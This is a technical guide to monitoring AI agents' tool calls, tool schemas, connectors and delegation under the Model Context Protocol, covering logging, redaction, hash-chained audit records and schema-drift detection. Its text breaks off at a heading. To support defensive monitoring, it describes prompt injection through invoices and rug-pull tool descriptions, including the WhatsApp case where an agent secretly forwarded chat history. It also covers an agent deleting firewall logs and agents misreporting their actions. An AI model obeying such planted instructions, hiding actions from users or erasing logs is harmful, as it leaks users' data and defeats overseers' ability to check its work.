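# Monitoring an AI Agent's Tool Calls, Tool Schemas, Connectors and Delegation

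## An AI agent's tools and connectors, and why they need watching

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. The model alone only produces text. To read a mailbox or pay a supplier, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. Each tool reaches its outside service through a connector, which is a configured link with its own credentials, permissions and set of tools. The integration layer is all the software between the model and those outside services.

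Monitoring this layer means recording what passes through it and looking for changes that need review. Much of the scrutiny of ordinary software happens before release, when reviewers can read the code and work out what the program may do. This works less well for agents. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that nobody can determine in advance exactly which tools an agent will invoke, because the choice depends on the task and on the data the agent encounters. The paper regards this flexibility as the feature that makes agents work (an agent that runs into an error should try another route), so a company cannot remove it without losing much of the benefit. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, and a record of its calls shows what it did within those limits.

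### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a company runs an agent in its accounts department. Suppliers send invoices by email. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the matching purchase order in the accounting system and, if the two agree, drafts a payment for a member of the finance staff to release. One connector lets it read messages in the mail system, and another lets it read purchase orders and create payment drafts in the accounting system. A person releases the payments because an agent that could release money on its own would hardly be doing low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

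Both connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents discover and call tools. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. Developers previously configured each link between a model and a service by hand, whereas the same MCP integration can serve many assistants. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, though downloads don't reliably show how many companies run agents. In an MCP deployment, the host is the application in which the agent runs, the client is the component of the host that exchanges messages, and the server is the program that offers an outside service's tools.

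Versions of the protocol are identified by date. The current version is 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol project's page on versioning, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. The July version removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now self-contained and includes its own protocol version and client identity. Older servers still use the handshake, and a company with many connectors will probably have both kinds for a while. A server can replace every tool it offers without any change in protocol version.

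An invoice for €4,250 arrives from a packaging supplier. Before the agent can act on it, the client has to find out what the accounting server offers. It sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a tool definition for each available tool. The definition of the payment tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_payment_draft",
  "description": "Draft a supplier payment for staff to release",
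  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "invoice_number": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"] }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_number", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The schema, under `inputSchema`, formally describes the tool's parameters. This one requires all four values and permits three currencies. It has no field for a bank account because the accounting system already holds each supplier's details. A definition can also include a schema for the output, and annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as whether the tool only reads data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come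 from a trusted server.

The host places the tools' names and descriptions in the model's context, alongside the text of the invoice, and the model chooses a tool based on that context. Rewording a description can therefore change the agent's behaviour even if the underlying code stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

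The model has already looked up the purchase order. It now selects `create_payment_draft` and supplies the arguments: the supplier's number, the invoice number, 4,250 and EUR. The client sends them in a `tools/call` request. A company may route these requests through a gateway, a proxy that can record, check or block them. In the current version of the protocol, requests over HTTP must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can recognise a payment call without opening the body, though it would normally need the body to check the amount. Some servers run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the client, so those calls would not pass through a gateway on the company network.

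The server checks the arguments and creates the draft using a credential, often an access token whose scopes (named permissions, such as permission to read purchase orders) limit what the call can do. Errico and colleagues note that some servers authenticate each user separately, while others rely on a token or key that a whole organisation shares, so the audit log records every action under the same identity. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the same paper cites research by Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled.

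The client adds the result, perhaps a draft number and a status, to the model's context as text, and the model decides what to do next. Outsiders can also reach the agent through tool results. The invoice had arrived as one, and if its sender had hidden instructions in it, the model might have followed them.

When an invoice comes from a supplier with no history, the agent also asks a second agent, which can search the company register and the web, to check the firm. This is delegation, in which one agent passes a task, and often some of its authority, to another. If the second agent also receives the first one's token, it can create payment drafts, although it only needs to look things up. The Model Context Protocol roadmap notes that the protocol's authorization assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent, but the caller is increasingly an agent, which may create sub-agents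 that should have narrower authority than their parent. The planned work includes a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation.

### What approval at installation leaves open

If a company approves the accounting connector in March, the server behind it may offer other tools or reach other data two months later. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May, warns that a server users already trust can often change its capability or its access to data without new approval. Users are often unaware of the change, whether it is malicious or well meant. For example, a server may make continual small improvements in the background until a service that was harmless when the company approved it can reach sensitive resources without any review. The agency gives no figure for how often this happens, so "often" rests on its judgement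 of existing implementations. The protocol's rules nevertheless show how it can happen.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server's tools may change over time. A server that supports change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement. The notice goes to the client software and does not have to reach a person. According to Errico and colleagues, almost all hosts enable new tools while the agent is running, so if a remote server adds a tool called `delete_repository` in an update, the agent can use it immediately. Users may also have approved the original tools without knowing much about them. The official GitHub server exposed more than 90 tools when Errico and colleagues examined it, and many hosts do not show users the tool descriptions by default.

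Permissions can change separately from the tools. An administrator might add a scope to the accounting token for a colleague's project, and the invoice agent, which shares the token, gains that scope too. The agent may then also get new tools, even though nobody has changed the server, because a server may be set up to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit.

A permission that was safe when granted can become unsafe even if it never changes. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation deploys an agent for procurement approvals, grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, and modifies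 contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The original permissions allowed all of this, but the risk grew as other agents came to trust the agent and an attacker became able to exploit that trust.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its tools and permissions don't. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says teams should be able to trace a change in an agent's behaviour to causes such as configuration updates, model updates and shifts in the input. The model's supplier might release a new version that looks up every purchase order twice. A large customer order might bring in a run of invoices from firms the agent has never dealt with, causing a run of delegations. Someone inspecting the connectors would find no change in either case.

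### Five signals in two groups

A company therefore has five kinds of change to look for. The agent's tool schemas may change and its connectors may gain wider access, both of which affect what it can do. The other three are changes in its behavior: which tools it uses, what parameters it supplies and how much it delegates.

| Signal | Example in the invoice agent | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
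| Altered tool schema | The payment tool gains an optional field for a bank account | The approved definition |
| Connector escalation | The accounting token gains permission to release payments | The approved permissions; past use, for permissions already granted |
| Unusual tool use | The agent starts searching years of old mail before each payment | Past behaviour |
| Unusual parameters | A draft for €42,500 to a supplier whose invoices run to about €4,000 | Past behaviour |
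| Delegation spike | One invoice leads to forty hand-offs, where one is usual | Past behaviour |

A person approved a particular tool definition and a particular set of scopes, so the current ones can be checked for an exact match. No one at the company decided, for example, how many messages the agent should read in a day, so the only point of comparison is the record of what it has usually done. Departures from that record are a matter of degree and therefore call for statistical thresholds.

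The division is not exact. "Connector escalation" and "delegation spike" have no standard definitions. Connector escalation covers growth in what a connector can reach or do, and growth in how much of the connector's existing permission the agent uses. Suppose the mail connector has always had access to every mailbox in the finance department, but the agent has only ever opened the one for invoices. If the agent starts opening the others, the approved permissions have not changed, and only a comparison with past use reveals the change. A delegation spike is a sudden rise above normal in the number of delegations, their depth (an agent delegates to an agent that delegates again) or their breadth (one agent hands work to many at once). Companies can also set fixed rules for behaviour, such as a maximum payment or a list of agents that may receive work, and can detect breaches of these rules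 without a record of past behaviour.

### Accidents and attacks produce the same signals

In September 2025 an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, with about 1,500 downloads a week, was modified to silently copy every outgoing message to an attacker's address. Errico and colleagues describe this attack and also mention a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of work-management software, that accidentally exposed data across different customers' accounts. In both cases, data went to people who should not have had it, through a server that its users had reason to trust.

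Each of the five signals can have an innocent or a malicious cause. A changed tool description may be a corrected spelling mistake, or it may be a rug pull, a malicious change to a tool after approval. The NSA recounts a case in which researchers demonstrated a rug pull against WhatsApp. Their server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, which led the client to expose messages held by a separate, trusted server. A payment draft ten times the usual size may come from a misplaced decimal point, instructions hidden in an invoice, or an order that really was ten times larger.

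Delegation is also hard to interpret. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes another hypothetical case, in which a small flaw in how several agents coordinate causes them to replan repeatedly and hand one another ambiguous subtasks. Tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources. The guidance also describes "sponge" attacks, which deliberately consume computing power or calls to outside services. The two could look identical on a graph of activity, and the NSA warns that attacks which exhaust a server through legitimate but overly complex tasks can be hard to tell from ordinary heavy load.

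Some harmful events involve neither an attacker nor a defect. Errico and colleagues distinguish cases where the agent causes harm while the system works as designed from software bugs, where behaviour contradicts the program's logic, and misconfigurations, which expose capabilities that operators never meant to grant. For example, the invoice agent might pass a whole email thread, including bank details, to the agent that checks suppliers, and that agent might paste the text into a web search. Every call would be well formed and within the calling agent's permissions. An attacker who works through the agent's own identity, as in the procurement scenario, also leaves log entries that look legitimate. To tell such cases apart, an investigator needs to know which message the agent had just read, which version of the tool definition it was using and whose credential the server used.

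## What to record about each tool call

Many companies could not give an investigator those facts. The MCP specification offers only basic guidance on logging and leaves the audit requirements to whoever builds the client or server. According to the NSA, many implementations therefore keep no log or record little beyond operational metadata. A metadata entry might show only that a request reached the accounting server at 09:12 and took 640 milliseconds. An engineer could use that to diagnose a slow server, but it would not help someone investigate a suspicious payment.

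### A complete record from the invoice agent

The record below describes the call that drafted the €4,250 payment. All its values are fictional. The strings that begin with `sha256` are hashes, shortened here to save space. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and any change to the data changes the hash.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-09-14T09:12:31.482Z",
  "duration_ms": 640,
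  "trace_id": "7c1e5b0a94d24f3e8a6b2d9017f4c3e5",
  "span_id": "b3f09a6d21c84e57",
  "parent_span_id": "4e7a10c9d85b2f36",
  "session_id": "invoices-2026-09-14-am",
  "user": "staff-0417",
  "trigger": "mail-message-88120",
  "agent": { "id": "invoice-agent", "version": "2.8.1" },
  "parent_agent": null,
  "model": "example-model-2026-08-20",
  "connector": "accounting-production",
  "tool": "create_payment_draft",
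  "definition_hash": "sha256:5d1f...c09a",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier_id": "S-20871",
    "invoice_number": "hmac:81b2...47fe",
    "amount": 4250.00,
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "credential": {
    "id": "token-0092",
    "owner": "finance-agents",
    "scopes": ["orders:read", "drafts:create"]
  },
  "approval": { "status": "not_required", "rule": "payment-drafts" },
  "outcome": "completed",
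  "result": {
    "reference": "D-55213",
    "bytes": 112,
    "hash": "sha256:e27a...10bd"
  },
  "observed_at": ["client", "gateway"]
}
```

The time, trace and session show where the call falls in a sequence. A trace is the linked record of one task, here the handling of one invoice, and a span is the record of one step in it. An investigator can follow the trace back to the mail call that returned the invoice and look there for hidden instructions. The session groups the traces from one run of the agent and shows what else the agent had handled that morning.

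The user field shows on whose behalf the agent acted. The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, so nobody asked for this payment, and the company has to decide what to enter. Here the record lists the employee responsible for the mailbox and, separately, the email that triggered the agent.

The agent and the model need separate version fields because they change separately. The company releases a new version of the agent when it edits the instructions or the code, whereas the model's supplier may replace the model without changing its name. The model name returned with the response is the better one to record because it can be more specific than the name the agent requested.

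The record should include both the connector and the tool because two servers can offer tools with the same name. The NSA describes how attackers exploited such collisions to make systems load code the attackers chose.

The definition hash identifies the version of the tool definition that the model had in its context. Suppose the server alters the payment tool at 11:00 and someone notices at 16:00. If 300 payment calls went through that day and 41 of them carry the new hash, staff have 41 drafts to check. Without the hash they would have to guess from the time of the change, and a client may go on using a cached definition after the server has replaced it. The company stores each full definition once, under its hash. (Computing a hash that ignores trivial differences takes some care, which the section on schemas covers.)

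The record holds an identifier for the credential and never the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could otherwise use the token. It also holds the credential's scopes at the time of the call, because an administrator may change them later. The parent agent field is empty here. When the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a new supplier, the records of the second agent's calls would have `invoice-agent` in this field.

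The approval field shows whether a person or a rule allowed the call. Here, a standing rule allows the agent to create drafts. The draft number, D-55213, links the agent's record to the accounting system's record of who later released the money.

The outcome field needs at least three values: completed, failed and denied. If an agent tries forty times to release a payment and is denied permission each time, the accounts don't change, so only the recorded denials show that it tried. A logger that checks only whether a response arrived can record a failed call as completed. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that an MCP server can return a tool's failure inside an otherwise successful response, marked `isError: true`.

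The size of the result is a simple measure of how much data the agent took. If a mail search usually returns 20 kilobytes and today returns 8 megabytes, a reviewer can notice the increase without reading the mail. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a stored copy matches what the agent received, but can't recover the text from it.

| Signal | Fields that show the change | Fields that help explain it |
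|---|---|---|
| Altered tool schema | Connector, tool, definition hash | Time, agent version |
| Connector escalation | Connector, credential, scopes, tool, arguments, result size | User, approval, time |
| Unusual tool use | Agent, tool, time, session, result size | Agent and model versions, trigger |
| Unusual parameters | Tool, arguments | Definition hash, earlier results in the trace |
| Delegation spike | Trace, agent, parent agent | Agent and model versions, trigger |

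To cover the first two rows, the company also has to log each `tools/list` response and each change to a credential. A call log doesn't show an altered tool that nobody has called yet or a new scope that no agent has used.

### Four places to observe a call

No single component can fill in the whole record. The agent's client can record which model made the choice, but only the accounting system can show whether a draft now exists.

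| Observation point | Visible there | Not visible there |
|---|---|---|
| Agent client | Definitions given to the model, full arguments, user, agent and model versions, calls to tools on the same machine | What the server did with the request; other software using the same credential |
| Gateway | Every call routed through it, from all agents, including those it refused | Local servers, calls that bypass it, the agent's planning |
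| Tool server | Requests from every client, the credential presented, errors inside the tool | The rest of the task; often the person or agent behind a shared token |
| Downstream service | The actual effect, such as a new draft or a sent message, and the account responsible | The trace, the tool definition and usually the agent; calls that failed earlier |

A gateway is often the easiest place to start because one installation covers many agents. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, which describes the company's own product, says the gateway logs the details of each MCP tool call that passes through it, the identity used, and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the site of another gateway vendor, TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) writes that a gateway alone does not provide a complete trace of an agent,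 because planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application never reach it. The NSA adds that few security proxies can interpret MCP and that those that can are still maturing, and it advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

The company often has the least control over the tool server, since an outside supplier may run it and not share its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns more generally that tools may operate outside the agent system's monitoring boundary, which makes their actions hard to account for.

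The attack on users of the unofficial Postmark server shows why recording tool calls at only one point is not enough. The server added the attacker's address to each email after the client had sent its request, so the client's record would have looked normal, with the right tool, recipient and text. The email service's own delivery log could have shown the extra recipient. Comparing the two records would have exposed the attack without any statistical analysis.

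The same comparison works for payments. Suppose that on one day the gateway records 312 completed calls to `create_payment_draft`, while the accounting system lists 315 new drafts under the agents' credential. One of the three extra drafts is a duplicate, created when the first request timed out and the client tried again, though the server had processed both requests. (The NSA notes that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect.) The other two came from a script on a developer's laptop that used the same token. The script may be harmless, but its calls bypassed the gateway, so the gateway log could not show them.

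Totals can match even when individual records differ, so the comparison should go record by record, using the draft number and the amount and allowing a few minutes for delays. A draft with no matching call suggests that someone is using the credential outside the monitored path. A call with no matching draft suggests a failure or a false report by the server. If the amounts differ, something changed the request on the way.

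The two records also need to be independent. If the same client writes both logs, they will contain the same errors, and an attacker who controls the client controls both. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. It warns that an agent may misrepresent its own actions, so a model's message that it has drafted the payment can't replace a log entry written by the surrounding software.

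### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If each client, gateway and server names its fields differently, someone has to translate them before anyone can compare the records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software produces traces, metrics and logs, publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each tool execution, named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. The attributes that matter most for monitoring are these:

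| Attribute | Content | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Name of the tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Identifier of this call | Recommended, if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | The tool's description | Recommended, if available |
| `error.type` | Kind of error | Required if the call failed |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Arguments | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Result | Opt-in |
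| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that produced the response (on the span for the model call) | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | All tool definitions available (on the span for the model call) | Opt-in |

"Opt-in" means that the software records the content only if someone turns that setting on. OpenTelemetry warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. With the default settings, a company could count its agent's tool calls but not detect unusual parameters. For example, it would know that the agent drafted a payment, but not the amount or the supplier.

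A second group of attributes describes the MCP exchange. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists the method, the protocol version, the session identifier and the address of any resource read. The method can be `tools/call`, `tools/list` or the notice that a server's list of tools has changed, so the same trace can show when the client fetched new definitions and when it used them. Servers on the July 2026 version of the protocol have no session, so the company has to supply its own identifier for each run.

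Joining the client's record with the server's requires the same trace identifier in both. A Model Context Protocol proposal, now final, specifies how the client sends it. The client puts a `traceparent` value, which contains the identifiers of the trace and the current span, in the request's `_meta` field, and a server that supports the convention attaches its own spans to that trace. OpenObserve notes that the method also works for servers on the user's machine, because the value is in the message rather than in an HTTP header. A `traceparent` doesn't authenticate the caller, who can copy or invent one, so the identity in the record should come from the credential.

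The standard tool and MCP attributes do not include the credential, its scopes, the approval or a hash of the definition in force, so a company has to add these under its own names. Wang advises keeping them alongside the standard attributes so that general-purpose tools can still read the record.

The names may yet change. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP into a separate repository. When Wang checked on 21 August, the conventions still had the status "Development" and the repository had no official release. Two copies of the same library may also label the same event differently, because OpenTelemetry tells libraries that adopted version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep producing the old names unless a user sets an environment variable.

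### How far existing software departs from the conventions

*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog at the Observability Summit in May 2026, compared 13 libraries, frameworks and platforms that claim to support OpenTelemetry. It placed five in the top tier, including Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework. Langfuse and OpenInference ranked lowest, and both replaced standard attribute names with their own by default. The ranking is one person's judgement, and the slides give no test method. A company can check for these faults in its own system, though some suppliers may have fixed theirs since May.

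Several of these instrumentation faults would disable a detector without causing an error. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span as attributes when it should have created a separate span for each, so a program that counts `execute_tool` spans would find none. Spring AI produced the right names but sent every value as text. Groves's example is a token count, but a payment amount of "4250" sent as text would also escape a check for payments above 4,000 until someone converted it to a number. A wrapper that records calls the framework already records can produce duplicates, which would double the tool's apparent use. Groves says dashboards show zeros when names don't match.

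Even OpenTelemetry's own Python package, which Groves rated the cleanest source of the newer format, used an older schema unless the user opted in. Groves found the widest variation in code that companies write for themselves. Some of it followed the conventions perfectly, and some was "wildly off". Such code will probably remain common. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) says that instrumenting each new framework still takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which a team of AI agents does much of the work and engineers review it.

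Both Groves and the November post use Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that checks telemetry against the conventions. Weaver can find a wrong name or type in a record, but it can't detect that a record is missing. To check for missing records, a company can make a test call with known arguments through each connector and confirm that exactly one complete record arrives. The company needs to repeat the test after every upgrade, since an upgrade may change the names.

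### What the security agencies ask operators to log

The NSA recommends logging every tool call and every model call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The log should also include source information from HTTP headers, where available, and let a reader follow a sequence of actions across sessions. It should help detect repeated or malformed requests, authorization failures and breaches of role-based permissions. The agency recommends sending the logs to the company's existing security monitoring, such as its SIEM, a system that gathers security events from many sources and searches them for suspicious patterns.

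The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, which covers agents in general, recommends recording more. Operators should log changes to identities and privileges, exchanges between agents, and the information that tools retrieved, and should keep tool results in a form people can read. When one agent delegates to another, they should record who granted the authority and when it expires. The guidance also recommends monitoring internal reasoning, which may be impossible in practice. As Wang notes, the OpenTelemetry spans for agents don't expose a model's private reasoning, so a company can log only what the supplier or the agent framework makes available.

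The two documents differ on how to record results, which matters in an investigation. If an invoice contained hidden instructions, the full text would show what they were. A hash would only prove that a saved copy was the one the agent had read, so it would be of little use without that copy. But keeping the full text of every result means keeping a second copy of much of the company's mail.

By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's request for exact parameters. For production systems where volume or sensitive content is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it on the span. The company can then let its monitoring staff search the call records freely while restricting the content to a few investigators. This arrangement comes closest to meeting both sets of demands,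 but it gives the company a second store to secure.

### Volume and sampling

The call records are small. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a day and makes six tool calls for each, and a record takes 1.2 kilobytes. That comes to 2,400 records and 2.9 megabytes a day, or about one gigabyte a year. The content sent to the model is much bigger, because the host resends the accumulated conversation at each step. With seven model calls per invoice and an average input of 60 kilobytes, the inputs alone take up 168 megabytes a day, or about 61 gigabytes a year. One agent's data would fit on a cheap disk, but a company may run hundreds of agents and pay its monitoring supplier by volume.

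Teams often save money by sampling, or keeping only some traces. Snowflake, which sells storage for such data, says this leaves gaps when teams need the data most. Rare events are easily lost this way. A company that keeps one trace in ten at random has a 10 per cent chance of retaining a single fraudulent payment, and about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of retaining at least one of five such payments in separate traces. It is better to keep every call record and sample only the content. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for this, since a hook that uploads content elsewhere should run whether or not the trace is sampled.

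Volume also makes logs harder to use. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance notes that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract useful information. It recommends storage-efficient methods. One such method is to store each tool definition once and refer to it by hash.

### Secrets and personal data in the arguments

No single list of sensitive fields will suit all tools. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) observes that the parameters of tool calls have a different structure every time. A payment call has four well-defined fields, but a web search by the agent that checks suppliers may contain anything, including the bank details that the invoice agent passed on by mistake. A company can instead list, for each tool, the fields that may appear in the log unchanged, and redact everything else.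 If the payment tool then gains a field for a bank account, the log shows the field's name but hides its value until someone has reviewed the field.

How the company redacts a value determines which checks remain possible. It should drop passwords and access keys, since no detector needs them. It has to keep amounts as numbers, because a hash of €42,500 doesn't show whether the amount is unusual. For invoice and bank account numbers, it is often enough to know whether two values are the same, and a hash preserves that. But an ordinary hash protects such values poorly. German bank account numbers have at most ten digits, so someone who obtained the log could hash all ten billion possibilities on a modern graphics card in seconds and look for a match. A keyed hash (the `hmac` value in the example record) prevents this search unless the attacker also has the secret key. The company has to store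 the key away from the log, and if it changes the key, it can no longer match old values with new ones.

Free text is harder to screen, because pattern matching finds an account number more reliably than a sentence about an employee's illness. The call record can hold the text's length and a note of any identifiers found in it, while the text itself goes to the restricted store.

Where redaction takes place also matters. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes redacting in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry and can also translate differing field names. One set of rules then covers many agents, but the unredacted text still travels from the agent to the collector. Redacting in the client avoids this but requires maintaining the rules in every client. TrueFoundry's gateway has a setting that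 removes three content fields from the traces it exports and keeps timings and token counts. Wang warns that teams should still check any other attributes they send.

### Retention

Neither the NSA guidance nor the Australian Signals Directorate guidance specifies how long to keep logs. The right period depends partly on law and contracts, and partly on what the company wants to compare. An accounts department is busiest at the end of the year, for example, so a company with only 90 days of records couldn't compare this December with the last. It might reasonably keep call records that contain little personal data for more than a year. Full content carries more risk and loses most of its value once the time for spotting a problem has passed, so the company might delete it after 30 or 60 days, with a way to preserve the relevant part when an investigation opens. If an attack is discovered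 after the content has been deleted, investigators will have only hashes and sizes.

### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent with enough access can destroy the evidence of what it did, even without malicious intent. In a hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider is entitled to have logs deleted. The guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

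The client can report its calls to a separate collector whose credential lets it add records to the store but not change or delete them. The agent's tools should not be able to reach that credential or administer the store. Gateway records are safer from tampering because the gateway normally runs on a different machine from the agent.

To detect tampering by someone who has access to the store, the company can chain the records together. Each record *r*ₙ gets a hash computed from its own content and the previous hash: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone alters or removes record 500, the recomputed hashes from that point on won't match the stored ones. An intruder could recompute the rest of the chain or cut off its end, so the company has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system the intruder can't reach. The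 chain protects records only after they enter it, so it will look intact if a compromised client sends a false record or never sends one. To detect that, the company has to compare the chained records with those from the gateway or the accounting system.

Read access is also risky. Snowflake suggests that customers ask its AI assistant to investigate their traces. If those traces contain the full text of an invoice with hidden instructions, the assistant reads the same instructions that misled the first agent. An assistant that reads logs should therefore have no tools that can change anything, and should see full content only when necessary for the investigation.

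## Detecting changes to tool definitions and schemas

To check whether a call used an approved version of a tool, the company has to compare the definition hash in the call record with the one it stored at approval. Schema drift is any difference between a tool's current schema or description and the approved version, whether harmless or malicious. The comparison works from the first day a connector is in use.

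### From the tool list to a stored hash

The client or gateway first sends `tools/list` to collect the definitions. The server may return them in several pages, so it has to read every page before treating a tool as removed. The list can also vary with the credential's scopes, so the company should fetch it with the credential the agent uses and store each approved definition under the connector, the scopes and the tool's name. The company should identify each connector with its own identifier, because the Model Context Protocol specification warns that two servers may report the same server name.

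The next step is to put each definition in canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing the same data. These two JSON fragments mean the same thing but have different hashes:

```json
{"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP"]}
{"enum":["EUR","USD","GBP"],"type":"string"}
```

RFC 8785, a specification for canonical JSON, removes such differences. It sorts the keys, drops the spaces and writes each number in one way, so 1.0 becomes 1. The second fragment is already in this form. *Axient* (2026), a paper on evidence for financial protocols that run on blockchains, applies RFC 8785 to a manifest and keeps the hash outside the text it covers, because inserting it would change that text. The same arrangement suits tool definitions.

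RFC 8785 does not change the order of lists. The order of the names under `required` has no meaning in JSON Schema, so the company can sort that list itself to avoid a false alarm when a server reorders it. The company should keep descriptions exactly as they arrive, including any invisible characters, because the model receives those too.

The hash should cover the tool's name, title, description, input schema, output schema and annotations. Some schema settings are easy to overlook. If a server adds the `x-mcp-header` property to a parameter such as `invoice_number`, the parameter's name and type stay the same, but the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where proxies along the route can read it. A schema can also use `$ref` to refer to a definition in another document. The hash then covers the reference but not the document, so the company has to hash the document as well or refuse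 the schema.

The company stores the approver's name, the date and the server's version with the definition and its hash. It also helps to hash the description, each schema and the annotations separately, because a mismatch then shows which part changed.

With older servers, the client can compare definitions at the start of each session, but the current protocol has no sessions, so the client or gateway should check every `tools/list` response before the definitions reach the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each response now includes `ttlMs`, a hint about how long the client may cache it. The specification's example sets `ttlMs` to 300,000 milliseconds, so a client that follows the hint could miss a change for up to five minutes. Servers don't have to send change notices, so the company should subscribe to them but also fetch the list at regular intervals.

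### An altered payment tool

In March the company approved `create_payment_draft`. At 11:00 on 14 September the gateway fetches the list again and computes a different hash. It retrieves the stored definition and prints the differences (the hashes are again fictional and shortened):

```diff
 accounting-production / create_payment_draft
 approved 2026-03-09   sha256:5d1f...c09a
 current  2026-09-14   sha256:9be2...41d7

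 description
-  Draft a supplier payment for staff to release
+  Draft a supplier payment for staff to release. If the invoice
+  shows a bank account, always copy it into payee_iban.

 inputSchema.properties
+  "payee_iban": { "type": "string" }

 inputSchema.required   unchanged
```

Until now the accounting system supplied the bank details, so an invoice could not affect where the money went. After the change, a forged invoice could put the forger's account into the draft, and only the person who releases payments could stop the payment. The change may still be legitimate, since suppliers do change banks and a developer may have wanted to save the finance staff some typing. A reviewer needs both parts of the diff to judge the change.

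A program that hashed only the names and types of the parameters would detect the new field but not the new sentence. The sentence is the more dangerous change, because without it the agent might leave an optional field empty. An attacker could also make the two changes separately, first adding an optional text field, which a reviewer might reasonably accept, and then adding the sentence some weeks later. The program would not detect the second change, because no name or type would differ.

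### The WhatsApp demonstration

In the rug pull that the NSA recounts, only the tool's description changed. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025), the original account, describes how researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that they controlled. The second server offered one tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`, which took no parameters and was described as returning a random fact. The user approved it. The NSA says the description changed after the second use, but the original account says it changed at the server's second launch. The tool kept its name, but the new description instructed the agent to redirect WhatsApp messages to a number the attackers chose, include the user's chat history, and not tell the user.

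The agent followed these instructions. A hash of names and types would have stayed the same because the tool still had no parameters, but a hash of the full definition would have changed at the second launch, before the agent sent any message.

The attack worked without the agent calling the malicious tool, because the tool's description was in the model's context alongside the WhatsApp tools. The call log would show only a `send_message` call to the trusted server, with an unfamiliar number as the recipient. The coding application Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed "Hi" and the stolen text was out of view to the right. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, risk generally depends on the combination of tools in a session. If an agent has both a trivial tool and a payment tool, the trivial tool's description therefore needs the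 same scrutiny as the payment tool's.

Invariant Labs adds that such a server could attack only during a short period or target only certain users. A central scanner with its own account might then receive the harmless description while the invoice agent received the hostile one, so the company should check the definitions that the agent's own client receives. It can also compare hashes of the definitions across clients, which should match when the clients use the same server version and scopes.

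### Sorting changes by consequence

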